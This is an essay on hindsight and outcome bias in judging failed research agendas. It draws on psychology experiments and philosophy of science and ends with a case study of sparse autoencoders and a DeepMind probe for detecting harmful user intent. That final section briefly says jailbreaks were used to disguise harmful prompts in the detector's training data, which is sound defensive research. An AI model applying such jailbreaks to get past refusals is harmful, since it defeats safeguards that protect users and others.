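# Hindsight bias in judging which research agendas were unproductive

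## How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand, once you know it happened. It can affect judgments of research because people mostly judge a project after it has ended, when they already know whether it worked. Suppose a laboratory spends four years on a method for reading the internal workings of neural networks. The method does no better than a much simpler one, the group moves to other work, and colleagues start saying the idea was obviously mistaken from the start. They may be right, but most of them did not say so four years earlier, and it is hard even for them to tell whether their confidence comes from what the laboratory could have known at the outset or from the result.

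A research agenda is a set of linked questions and methods that a group pursues for years towards a stated goal. Agendas are harder to judge than single experiments, partly because they involve so many choices, and partly because nobody can observe what would have happened had the group not pursued the agenda. This problem is common in research on the safety of artificial intelligence, where several agendas have ended or shrunk without the result they sought. Some of these belong to interpretability, where researchers try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Others belong to adversarial robustness, where researchers try to build models that still answer correctly when someone has altered the input to fool them. Agent foundations, the most abstract of these fields, is mathematical and philosophical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue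 goals.

Hindsight bias is closely related to outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out. The two can occur separately. A critic might accurately remember that a laboratory's method had a one-in-three chance of working and still think worse of the decision to try it because it failed. The critic's mistake is to let the result count against a decision whose odds were already known.

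### Misjudging what was foreseeable

The classic experiments on hindsight bias used wars and psychotherapy, not research. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel a description of about 150 words of an event they probably knew little about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. Everyone then used the passage to estimate the probability of each outcome. Because Fischhoff had assigned students to groups at random, a consistent gap between the groups had to come from the added sentence.

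Students who read only the passage on the Gurkha war gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Students who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff could make 24 such comparisons across all the events and groups, and the reported outcome gained probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The pattern was the same whether or not the report was true. A report roughly doubled the odds people gave an outcome, and the proportional effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely to begin with. This suggests that people reviewing failed research will shift their judgment most on the failures they least expected.

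The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one of Fischhoff's groups, students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, and students who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. So the students also gave more weight to facts that fitted the outcome they believed. Someone rereading the early papers of an abandoned agenda could easily do the same, and see a caveat that looked routine when it was written as a warning that the authors ignored.

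Fischhoff's next two experiments make it hard to explain these results entirely as students reasonably learning from the outcome. In the second experiment, he told 80 students how the event had ended and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who really had not known, a gap statistically indistinguishable from the original 10.8. In the third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers, and those who knew an outcome credited their uninformed peers with 8.7 points of extra foresight. Learning how a war ended may justify revising one's view of the war, but it does not justify revising one's view of what an uninformed student would have guessed about it.

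Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. In Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), students estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A researcher who sincerely recalls having doubted an agenda all along may therefore be wrong.

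### Results that seem obvious once known

*On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) is closer to the present subject because it examines how people judge scientific findings. It begins with two complaints an outsider can make about a piece of research. The first is that the problem was not worth the money. If someone has explained the project properly, scientists have little professional standing to dispute this, because it is a judgment about what matters. The second is that the results were so predictable that nobody needed to do the study, which is a claim of fact and may be false.

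In their experiments, all the participants read how a study worked. Some then learned its result, while others considered the same result only as a possibility. Those who had learned the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce it again.

The 1977 finding has held up in the one replication listed for it in FORRT's replication atlas, a public catalogue of repeated studies. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40, meaning that the two group averages differed by 0.40 standard deviations. By the usual conventions, this is between a small and a medium effect. The same team repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, which asks people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, with 890 participants and found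 a larger effect of d = 0.60.

The replication record for that second experiment is more mixed. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. A small effect (d = 0.12) appeared only in an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons. They conclude that the original experiment replicates poorly. FORRT also lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but that study added the same questions about depressive symptoms as the Brazilian one and may come from the same project, so it would be unwise to count it as independent. On balance the effect looks real, but its size looks much less settled than textbook accounts suggest, so 10.8 points should not be used as a fixed correction for hindsight.

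Doubts also remain about how far the bias affects researchers looking back at their own results. For *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, which means they had fixed their questions and analyses before seeing any results. If hindsight bias were strong in this group, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected afterwards than those who had not. The correlation between preregistering and how expected the results seemed was −0.01. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that the team had not foreseen this and now thinks psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The survey is limited as a test because it relied on presenters' accounts of their own expectations and did not assign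 anyone to preregister, but it is a reason not to assume that every confident verdict on an old agenda comes from bias.

Failed agendas may be especially risky to judge, because news of a failure usually comes with an explanation, in a retrospective essay or a critical paper. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1995 experiment by Wong, who gave participants twelve studies of teaching methods, each with either its real result or the opposite one. Adding an explanation made the result seem more obvious. A good post-mortem may therefore teach readers why an agenda failed but also leave them too sure that they would have predicted the failure.

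### Judging the same decision by two endings

The findings so far concern estimates of probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that outcomes also distort how people rate decisions, even when the odds are stated. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates read about medical choices. In one, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

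The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's choice averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and the two versions equally the rest of the time.

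Misunderstanding the question does not fully explain the bias. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said that they had not taken it into account, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

The students may have imagined that the physician knew some extra fact that they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles, and told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled each one, so the gambler could not have known anything more about the result. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

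In the same experiment, some participants judged cases in which the man took the safe $200 and then found out what the gamble would have paid. They rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at only 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way. Research agendas similarly compete for people and money, so an agenda may come to look foolish because a rival approach did well, rather than because of anything in its own record. Comparing it with the rival is fair when deciding what to do next, but does not show that anybody could have picked the winner beforehand.

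Their fifth experiment is the neatest, because a good outcome led participants to trust the worse decision maker. Members of a class on decision making imagined another student drawing a card for them both, either from an ordinary deck, half red and half black, or from a mystery deck of unknown composition. Each of them would win $20 if the card was red. In one condition the student drew from the mystery deck, won, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching was a poor choice, because a red card is some evidence that the mystery deck holds plenty of red. In another condition the student drew from the mystery deck, lost, and switched, which was sensible. After the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

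Baron and Hershey's small samples would not count for much by themselves. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated their first experiment with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one ending to a given case, and found large effects, between d = 0.77 and d = 1.1. Part of the increase probably comes from the change of design, because Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings, and many of them remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was d = 0.64. Outcome bias therefore has firmer experimental support than hindsight bias, at least for short descriptions of other people's choices. These experiments do not show whether specialists reviewing four years of work in their own field do better or worse than students reading a paragraph. Specialists have more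 evidence to draw on, but they also have reputations and funding at stake, which the students did not.

### What helps, and what does not

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to prevent it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect. This agrees with the behavior of the students, who knew that outcomes should not count but counted them anyway. On this evidence, a reviewer who begins an assessment of a failed agenda by acknowledging hindsight bias has done very little to avoid it.

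Considering how things might have gone otherwise works better at reducing hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who had to think about other ways the research could have turned out showed a smaller hindsight effect, though it did not disappear. Munnich and colleagues may have found the same remedy by accident. They meant to show that knowing a study's result makes alternatives harder to imagine, and asked all their participants, 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students, to explain how each of four studies might have come out differently. They found little hindsight bias in either group and suggest that the exercise may have removed it. This is plausible but unproven, because they had no comparison group that skipped the exercise.

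The number of thoughts people must produce about an alternative outcome also affects how likely they find it. In an experiment by Sanna and colleagues, which Munnich's team describes, participants who had to produce two thoughts about an alternative ending to the Gurkha war came to find that ending more likely. Participants who had to produce ten found it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of coming up with them as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. This suggests that anyone reviewing an abandoned agenda would do better to ask for a couple of realistic routes to success than for an exhaustive list.

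Another approach is to go back to what people wrote at the time. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff thinks that even arguing against inevitability is probably not enough. He recommends looking for the original uncertainty in the transcripts, notebooks and diaries of people who did not yet know the outcome. The biographer Douglas Freeman tried, while writing about each period of Robert E. Lee's life, not to know what came after it. Fischhoff notes that this is hard when the outcome is as widely known as Lee's surrender at Appomattox. For research, the equivalent records are proposals, reviews and recorded forecasts. More recently, Fischhoff has said only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

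### How far a failure should count

Outcomes should still carry some weight, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge in their work on outcome bias. Their experiments gave judges all the relevant information the decision maker had, which evaluators seldom have in practice. A funder cannot see all the conversations, unpublished pilot results or private doubts that went into an agenda, so a bad outcome is some evidence about them. Baron and Hershey add that such evidence is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. People who depend on grants sometimes have such a motive.

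So the sensible question is how much a failure should lower one's opinion of a choice, and a made-up example is enough to show how the answer works. Call a choice sound if it was a good one on the evidence available when someone made it. Suppose that 70% of the agendas in some field are sound choices. Research is difficult, so even sound choices fail 60% of the time, while unsound ones fail 90% of the time. Out of 100 agendas, 70 are sound and 42 of those fail. The other 30 are unsound and 27 of those fail. That makes 69 failures, of which 42 were sound choices:

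P(sound | failure) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.69 ≈ 0.61

An observer who knows only that an agenda failed should therefore lower their confidence that it was a sound choice from 70% to about 61%. Defenders of a failed agenda are wrong to stay at 70%, as they do when they say that the result has no bearing on whether they chose well. But the justified drop is only nine points, and any further drop is hindsight bias. A critic who treats every failure in this imaginary field as proof of a bad choice will be wrong about 42 of the 69 failed agendas.

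A success is more informative than a failure here, because most agendas in this field fail whether people choose well or badly. Only 31 of the 100 agendas succeed, and 28 of those are sound, so a success should raise confidence that an agenda was sound from 70% to about 90%. If sound choices failed only 20% of the time, as they might in some routine engineering, there would be 14 sound failures and 27 unsound ones, and a failure should lower that confidence to about 34%. A good deal of unfairness towards speculative research may come from judging it as if sound choices rarely failed.

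Hindsight bias can distort the starting figure in this calculation. Suppose the critic, knowing how things ended, rereads the original proposal, finds it weak, and starts from 50% instead of 70%. The critic then adjusts for the failure as usual and arrives at 40%. Each step looks reasonable, but the critic has counted the failure twice, once when rereading the proposal and again when adjusting for the outcome, so the result is about 21 points too low. Fischhoff's students judged different facts relevant depending on which ending they had read, which suggests that people can easily make this error without noticing.

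Outcomes can also legitimately guide later choices, without assigning blame for earlier ones. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition. Each card gives the player information about the deck, and so about whether to draw from it again. Similarly, the failure of one interpretability method can be a good reason to expect less of similar methods, and a laboratory would be foolish to ignore it when choosing what to try next. But the group that chose the failed method did not have this evidence at the time. People confuse judging the earlier choice with making the next one when they say that an agenda "was" a mistake and mean only that they would not start it today.

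A failure should also count for less as the judge learns more about the original decision. The nine-point drop was right for an observer who knew only that the agenda had failed. Someone who has read the proposal and the early results, and knows what alternatives the group had, needs the outcome much less as a clue to what the group knew. If the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, the failure should not change the judgment at all. Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel was meant to approximate this case.

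## What separates a misdirected agenda from a reasonable bet that failed

A judge who sets the outcome aside has to look at the choice itself. The choice may be sound or unsound, and the agenda may then succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. The made-up field of 100 agendas, 70 of them sound choices, divides among them like this:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound choice** | Good bet that paid off: 28 | Reasonable bet that failed: 42 |
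| **Unsound choice** | Misdirected agenda that got lucky: 3 | Misdirected agenda that failed: 27 |

A reasonable bet that failed was worth pursuing on the evidence available at the time. A misdirected agenda was a poor choice on that evidence, whatever happened afterwards, so the three lucky successes were misdirected too. The failures in the right-hand column include 42 reasonable bets and 27 misdirected agendas, so telling which kind a failed agenda was takes evidence beyond the failure itself.

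People seldom investigate lucky successes. A laboratory that succeeds despite a poor choice has little reason to write a post-mortem, and outcome bias makes others more willing to trust its judgment next time. Researchers who examine only their field's failures will therefore overlook some of its bad decisions, and may even copy them.

### How often good bets fail

Suppose a funder backs ten agendas, each with a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that they are independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more or less likely. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is:

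1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Suppose a funder backs ten equally expensive research agendas, each with an independent 10% chance of success. On average nine will fail, and the chance that more than half fail is above 99%. This could still be an excellent use of money. If each success is worth 20 times the cost of an agenda, the funder can expect to get back twice what it spends.

Now suppose a critic says that each of these agendas had only a 1% chance of success, which would have made them a waste of money. An onlooker thinks the critic and the funder are equally likely to be right, and then one agenda fails. The critic gave failure a 99% chance and the funder gave it 90%, so the onlooker's confidence in the funder should drop from 50% to about 48%. Even if all ten fail, it should drop only to about 28%. When both sides expect success to be rare, it takes many failures to tell who was right, and most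 fields do not have ten comparable agendas.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the agendas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose all ten rest on one shared assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, and the funder still expects one success on average, but the chance of getting at least one falls to about 45%. So ten choices may each look sound but together divide a field's effort poorly. The remedy is to spread the risk, which Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give as a reason for a field to pursue several lines of research at once.

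### Judging a programme by its record so far

Calculations like these require odds that researchers rarely have. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) proposed looking instead at how researchers respond when their predictions fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of central assumptions, which its adherents refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the adherents keep the core and revise the auxiliary hypotheses.

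Karl Popper thought it was unscientific to rescue a refuted theory by adding assumptions for the purpose. Lakatos, who was revising Popper's work, allowed it if the changes led to successful new predictions. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts unexpected facts and at least some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. His favorite example of a progressive programme was Newton's physics, which Edmond Halley used to predict when and where a comet would return. His favorite example of a degenerating one was Marxism, which had predicted that the working class would grow poorer. After living standards rose instead, Marxists explained the rise with a theory of imperialism.

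Suppose a method for interpreting neural networks fails a test, and its developers reply that the network was too small. That reply might be an excuse or a discovery. If it leads them to a specific prediction about larger networks that proves correct, the programme is progressing despite the failed test. If they give a new reason after each failure, and none of the reasons leads to a successful prediction, the programme is degenerating.

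Lakatos at first gave a research programme no credit for explaining facts that were already known. He later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment, under which a known fact counts if the programme's core was not devised to explain it. For example, astronomers had long known about a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity explained it, although he had designed the theory to solve other problems. By the same reasoning, a research method should earn more credit for solving a problem its developers never had in mind than for doing well on the examples they used to build it.

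This test appeals to anyone worried about hindsight because it does not require knowing how the programme ended. A reviewer can pick a date, look only at the predictions and results up to then, and judge whether the programme was progressing. But the test needs a record of predictions and results, so a reviewer cannot use it to judge whether anyone should have started the programme.

### Feyerabend's objection

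Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, pointed out that a degenerating programme may recover. Funders who cut off every degenerating programme will therefore end some that would have recovered. But if researchers may continue regardless, calling a programme degenerating rules nothing out, and Lakatos's position is little different from Feyerabend's own, which he summed up as "Anything goes".

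A research programme that looks worse than its rival can later overtake it. In 1974 Lakatos's student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ scores, one by environment and the other by heredity. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with its rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively between generations. Heredity could not explain these gains, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers. The environmental programme took the lead, so a funder who had acted on Urbach's judgment would have backed the wrong programme.

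Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal and not advice. He said researchers may stick with a degenerating programme if they honestly admit that its predictions have failed or that it has stopped making new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this, in Feyerabend's political terms, to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos never published an answer, and his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many cheerful threats but no counterargument. The encyclopedia's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* notes that Lakatos also never said how to measure degeneration or when it becomes fatal.

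Feyerabend seems right that the label cannot serve as a rule for stopping, but his objection is much weaker against judgments of past agendas. A reviewer can check for the honest record that Lakatos demanded by finding out whether a group reported its failed predictions and whether it narrowed its claims as the failures accumulated. Feyerabend's dilemma also treats the decision as all or nothing, whereas a field can cut a programme from 50 researchers to five and still leave it a chance of recovery. Five may not be the right number, but a group that kept all 50 through years of failed predictions would need a better defense than the mere possibility of a recovery.

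### Deciding what deserves work

Philosophers distinguish whether an idea is true from whether it deserves work now, which they call pursuit-worthiness. Larry Laudan drew the distinction in 1977, partly to explain how it can be rational to work on a new theory that has less support than its established rival. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robert Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Most research at the time favored stomach acid, so other doctors had good reason not to accept the new theory, but it was still well worth investigating.

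Feyerabend doubted that anyone could make such a judgment in advance. He wrote that demanding a guarantee of performance before pursuing an idea is "putting the cart before the horse", because only the research itself can supply one. Fischer answers that researchers, like poker players, can have reasons without a guarantee. Fischer also distinguishes a project's worth before anyone pursues it from its worth once the results are in, and warns that judging past efforts by present standards risks anachronism.

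Laudan judged research traditions by their rate of progress, and thought it always rational to pursue the one solving problems fastest. His test has the same weakness at the start as Lakatos's, since a new idea has no rate of progress until somebody has worked on it. The result also depends on the period one chooses. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, which looks like stagnation, but the field's record since the early twentieth century is one of the great successes of science. A critic who knows how an agenda ended can easily pick the years that make it look worst.

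A low rate of progress may also just mean that few people were working on the problem. Duerr and Fischer point to general relativity, which flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from 1925 to 1955, and then revived. By Laudan's test, physicists would have had little reason to pursue it during those thirty years. An agenda that produced little with three researchers has not failed in the same way as one that produced little with 300.

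### Criticizing the question

In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) start from what makes a pursuit open to criticism rather than what makes it promising. They treat a pursuit as a practice of asking and answering questions, which has its own norms, and hold that people can criticize a pursuit that breaches them. Fischer describes two kinds of these norms. An obligation requires some scientists with the right capability to pursue a question if it has a certain feature. During a pandemic, for example, some scientists who can work on a vaccine should do so. A prohibition bars all scientists from pursuing a question that has a certain defect. An experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily would breach a prohibition.

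A critic can apply norms like these without knowing the outcome, as long as the feature or defect was visible at the time. For instance, a reader of the proposal could have noticed that a question was too vague for any result to answer. Other defects appear only later, as when a question rests on an assumption that everybody had good reason to believe and that the research itself then overturned. Blaming the researchers for such a defect would rely on hindsight, so the critic has to show that the defect existed and was visible at the time.

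The obligation requires only that *some* capable scientists take up the question, so a field can meet it without sending everyone. But it does not specify how many are enough, or what to do when a question has both attractive features and defects, as most do. DiMarco and Khalifa allow one norm to override another. Duerr and Fischer object that this gives too little guidance when several flawed projects compete for the same people, and they propose weighing costs and benefits from the start.

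### Weighing gains against costs

The economic approach goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses are plentiful and that testing them is expensive. Fischer writes the basic idea as a formula:

pursuit-worthiness = expected epistemic gain − cost

An epistemic gain is anything that increases or improves knowledge. The expected gain of an agenda is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Including the value of failures in this sum can change whether an agenda is worth pursuing. Suppose an agenda needs an expected gain of at least two units to justify the effort, and has a 5% chance of a success worth 30. If failure would teach nothing, the expected gain is 1.5 and the agenda is not worth pursuing. If a clear failure would be worth even one unit, because it would steer other people away from a dead end,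 the expected gain rises to 2.45 and the agenda is worth pursuing.

Fischer notes that the probability of a successful result depends on whether what the researchers are looking for exists and whether their methods can detect it. If an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and the method would detect that only 20% of the time, the chance of success is 10%. A failure would then provide almost no evidence about whether the idea is right.

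Nobody can calculate most real cases this way, because gains in knowledge and costs in money have no common unit, and in basic research people often cannot list all the possible results. Duerr and Fischer therefore replace the arithmetic with judgment, in what they call the virtue-economic account. They estimate an idea's benefits from the theoretical virtues it is likely to show if the work goes well, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. They weigh these benefits mainly against the mental effort the idea requires, which is lower when the idea is simple, fits with what researchers already know, or lets them borrow methods from another field by analogy.

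The judge in this account is an idealized scientist who has all the relevant knowledge of the time and no personal stake. For historical cases, Duerr and Fischer would use the background knowledge and assumptions of the people involved. They separate whether a pursuit was rational from whether it led to progress or a dead end. So the account is explicitly meant for judging a pursuit without considering its outcome, and in this respect it suits failed agendas better than Laudan's test does.

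In practice, hindsight can still affect how judges weigh the virtues. Reasonable judges may rank the virtues differently, and Duerr and Fischer accept that such judges will sometimes disagree. A critic who knows that a complicated method failed may sincerely decide that simplicity was always the most important virtue. As a safeguard, Duerr and Fischer require a judge's weights to fit that judge's verdicts on other cases, especially admired successes. If the critic thinks that complexity should have ruled out the failed method, it should count just as heavily against an equally complicated method that worked. Few critics are likely to make this check unprompted, but it takes little effort and exposes standards invented to fit one failure.

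Their account also deliberately ignores salaries, equipment and practical benefits, which matter to a laboratory, and it concerns theories more than experiments. Anyone judging research with a practical goal, such as making AI systems safer, would have to consider what the account leaves out.

### Four questions to ask of any agenda

None of these philosophers offers a checklist for failed agendas. But their arguments can be summarized as four questions, and a reviewer can try to answer all of them from evidence that was available at the time:

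1. Would success have served the goal?
2. Were the odds, on the evidence of the time, worth the cost compared with the alternatives?
3. Could the work tell success from failure?
4. Did effort follow the evidence, both in its timing and in its share of the field?

**Would success have served the goal?** This question concerns the value of a success in the economic formula, and answering it takes the least knowledge of what happened. A reviewer imagines that everything in the proposal had worked and asks what would have followed. A method might describe the inside of a neural network exactly as promised but not help anyone find dangerous behavior. If people could have seen this at the outset, a high chance of success would not have made the agenda a reasonable bet. The reviewer should use the goal that the group had at the time, because what people value can change. The discovery of the Higgs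 boson was a triumph, but it disappointed many physicists who had hoped for signs of something beyond their existing theory. Their disappointment is no reason to think that the search had a poor goal.

**Were the odds worth the cost?** Hindsight distorts this judgment most, because it inflates how likely the failure seemed beforehand. Foresight is also limited. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, whose argument Fischer discusses, looked at studies comparing reviewers' scores with the later success of the work and concluded that success is somewhat predictable up to about five years ahead, but not further. Fischer disputes Shaw's broader conclusion that choices among long-term projects are a matter of taste, but agrees that the success of basic research is harder to predict. A critic of an agenda meant to last a decade should therefore have to show that the group's estimate was far outside what informed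 people could reasonably have believed, not just somewhat too hopeful.

A realistic comparison also has to use alternatives that were open to the same people, given their skills and equipment. A mathematician who gives up on an abstract problem, for example, can't immediately do the work of an experienced engineer. Fischer thinks there may be no meaningful way to compare two projects that aim at very different kinds of knowledge.

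**Could the results have distinguished success from failure?** A progressive programme in Lakatos's sense must make predictions that can fail, and the economic formula assigns an experiment little value for results it could not detect. A reviewer can check whether the original plans named a result that would have counted against the idea and included a test sensitive enough to detect it. Without such a test, a group may carry on for years because no result gives it a reason to stop. When it does stop, nobody can be sure whether the idea was wrong or the execution was poor.

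**Did effort follow the evidence?** This question is about what happened after the start, so it uses interim results but not the final one. Suppose an agenda begins with a 30% chance of success. If it is going to work, there is an 80% chance of an encouraging sign within two years, and if it is not, there is still a 20% chance of one. Two years pass with no sign. The chance of success is now:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10

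Suppose the agenda needs two two-year stages, each costing $1 million, and success would be worth $10 million. At the start, the expected return was $3 million and the total cost was $2 million, so the agenda was a good bet. After two years without a sign of success, spending another $1 million has an expected return of slightly less than $1 million, so continuing is no longer worth the cost. A group that continues at full strength is making a mistake, even though it was right to begin.

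The share of researchers working on an agenda matters because the agenda can be a good use of five people's time but a bad use of half the field's. The first few may take the easiest and most informative steps, and each person who joins later adds less and leaves some alternative unexplored. No single group controls this share, so the fault may lie with funders or fashion rather than the researchers.

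An agenda can meet some of these criteria and fail others. It might have a worthwhile goal and fair odds but no way of detecting failure, or it might begin well and go on too long. Calling such an agenda "misdirected" is too blunt unless the critic says which part went wrong and when. Those details also make the verdict more useful, because researchers can improve a poor test but need to work on something else if the goal would not have helped.

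Some agendas are also valuable even if their central assumptions prove wrong. Before 2012, physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that the Large Hadron Collider would find either the Higgs boson or some other new phenomenon in its place. Fischer calls this a no-lose situation, because every foreseeable result would have been a significant advance. Few agendas have that assurance, but many produce tools and techniques along the way. Duerr and Fischer count these by-products as benefits whether or not the main idea succeeds. When we judge the original choice, we should count by-products to the extent that people could have expected them. Those that the defenders of a failed agenda discover only afterwards are still worth having, but they do not show that the agenda was a good bet. Nor should we count an unforeseeable failure against the original choice.

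## Sparse autoencoders, a verdict that keeps changing

Researchers have changed their minds about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) several times in three years, so any judgment of the agenda by its results depends on when it is made. SAEs became one of the most popular subjects in interpretability in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results and lowered the priority of its SAE research, and some people in the field soon said that SAEs did not work. Since then researchers have found tasks that suit SAEs better, new reasons to distrust the usual ways of measuring them, and some evidence that bad labels caused part of the early failure.

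### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, that changes from layer to layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. They hold much of what the model has computed about the text, but people can't read them directly because a single activation tends to respond to several unrelated things.

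One explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model has more concepts to represent than numbers to put them in. The model therefore gives each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, and adds together the patterns of the few concepts that apply to the current token. If this is right, it may be possible to start from the sum and recover the parts. An SAE is a second network that tries to do so. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form:

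Encoder: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The encoder multiplies x by a table of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function f that turns most of the results into zeros. The output, z, is the sparse code, which has many more entries than x. Each entry corresponds to one item in a learned dictionary, and each item has its own direction. The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its entry in z and adds the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. For Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov's team trained dictionaries of 73,728 items and allowed between 80 and 320 nonzero entries at a time.

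Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which penalizes using many items, and λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. (Some designs drop the second term and keep only the K largest entries.) Researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for, which is much of the SAE's appeal. But the loss doesn't reward items for matching concepts that the model actually uses. Researchers hope that training for accurate reconstruction with few items will produce such matches.

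The items are also unlabeled. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They can then test whether the label predicts which new texts will activate the item.

The early results were striking. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that SAEs trained on a small one-layer model found items for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would eventually break any activation down into a complete set of the model's true concepts. A safety researcher could then look through the active items for signs of deception without guessing beforehand what form it would take.

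### DeepMind's test

An SAE's accuracy is hard to check because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts. So in a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs could help with a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious tasks later, they should already make something new possible. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model. Such a detector has to handle kinds of attack that were absent from its training data, and the team thought SAEs might have an advantage there.

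The competing method was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and classifies the prompt by the total. Researchers fit the weights using labelled examples. An SAE probe works in the same way but uses only a few items from the sparse code. The team expected an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and expected an SAE probe to have less opportunity to do so because it was restricted to a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence.

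The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless requests from another. The team disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The final test was out-of-distribution, meaning it used kinds of prompts the probes had not trained on. These came from other collections and included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The model was the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

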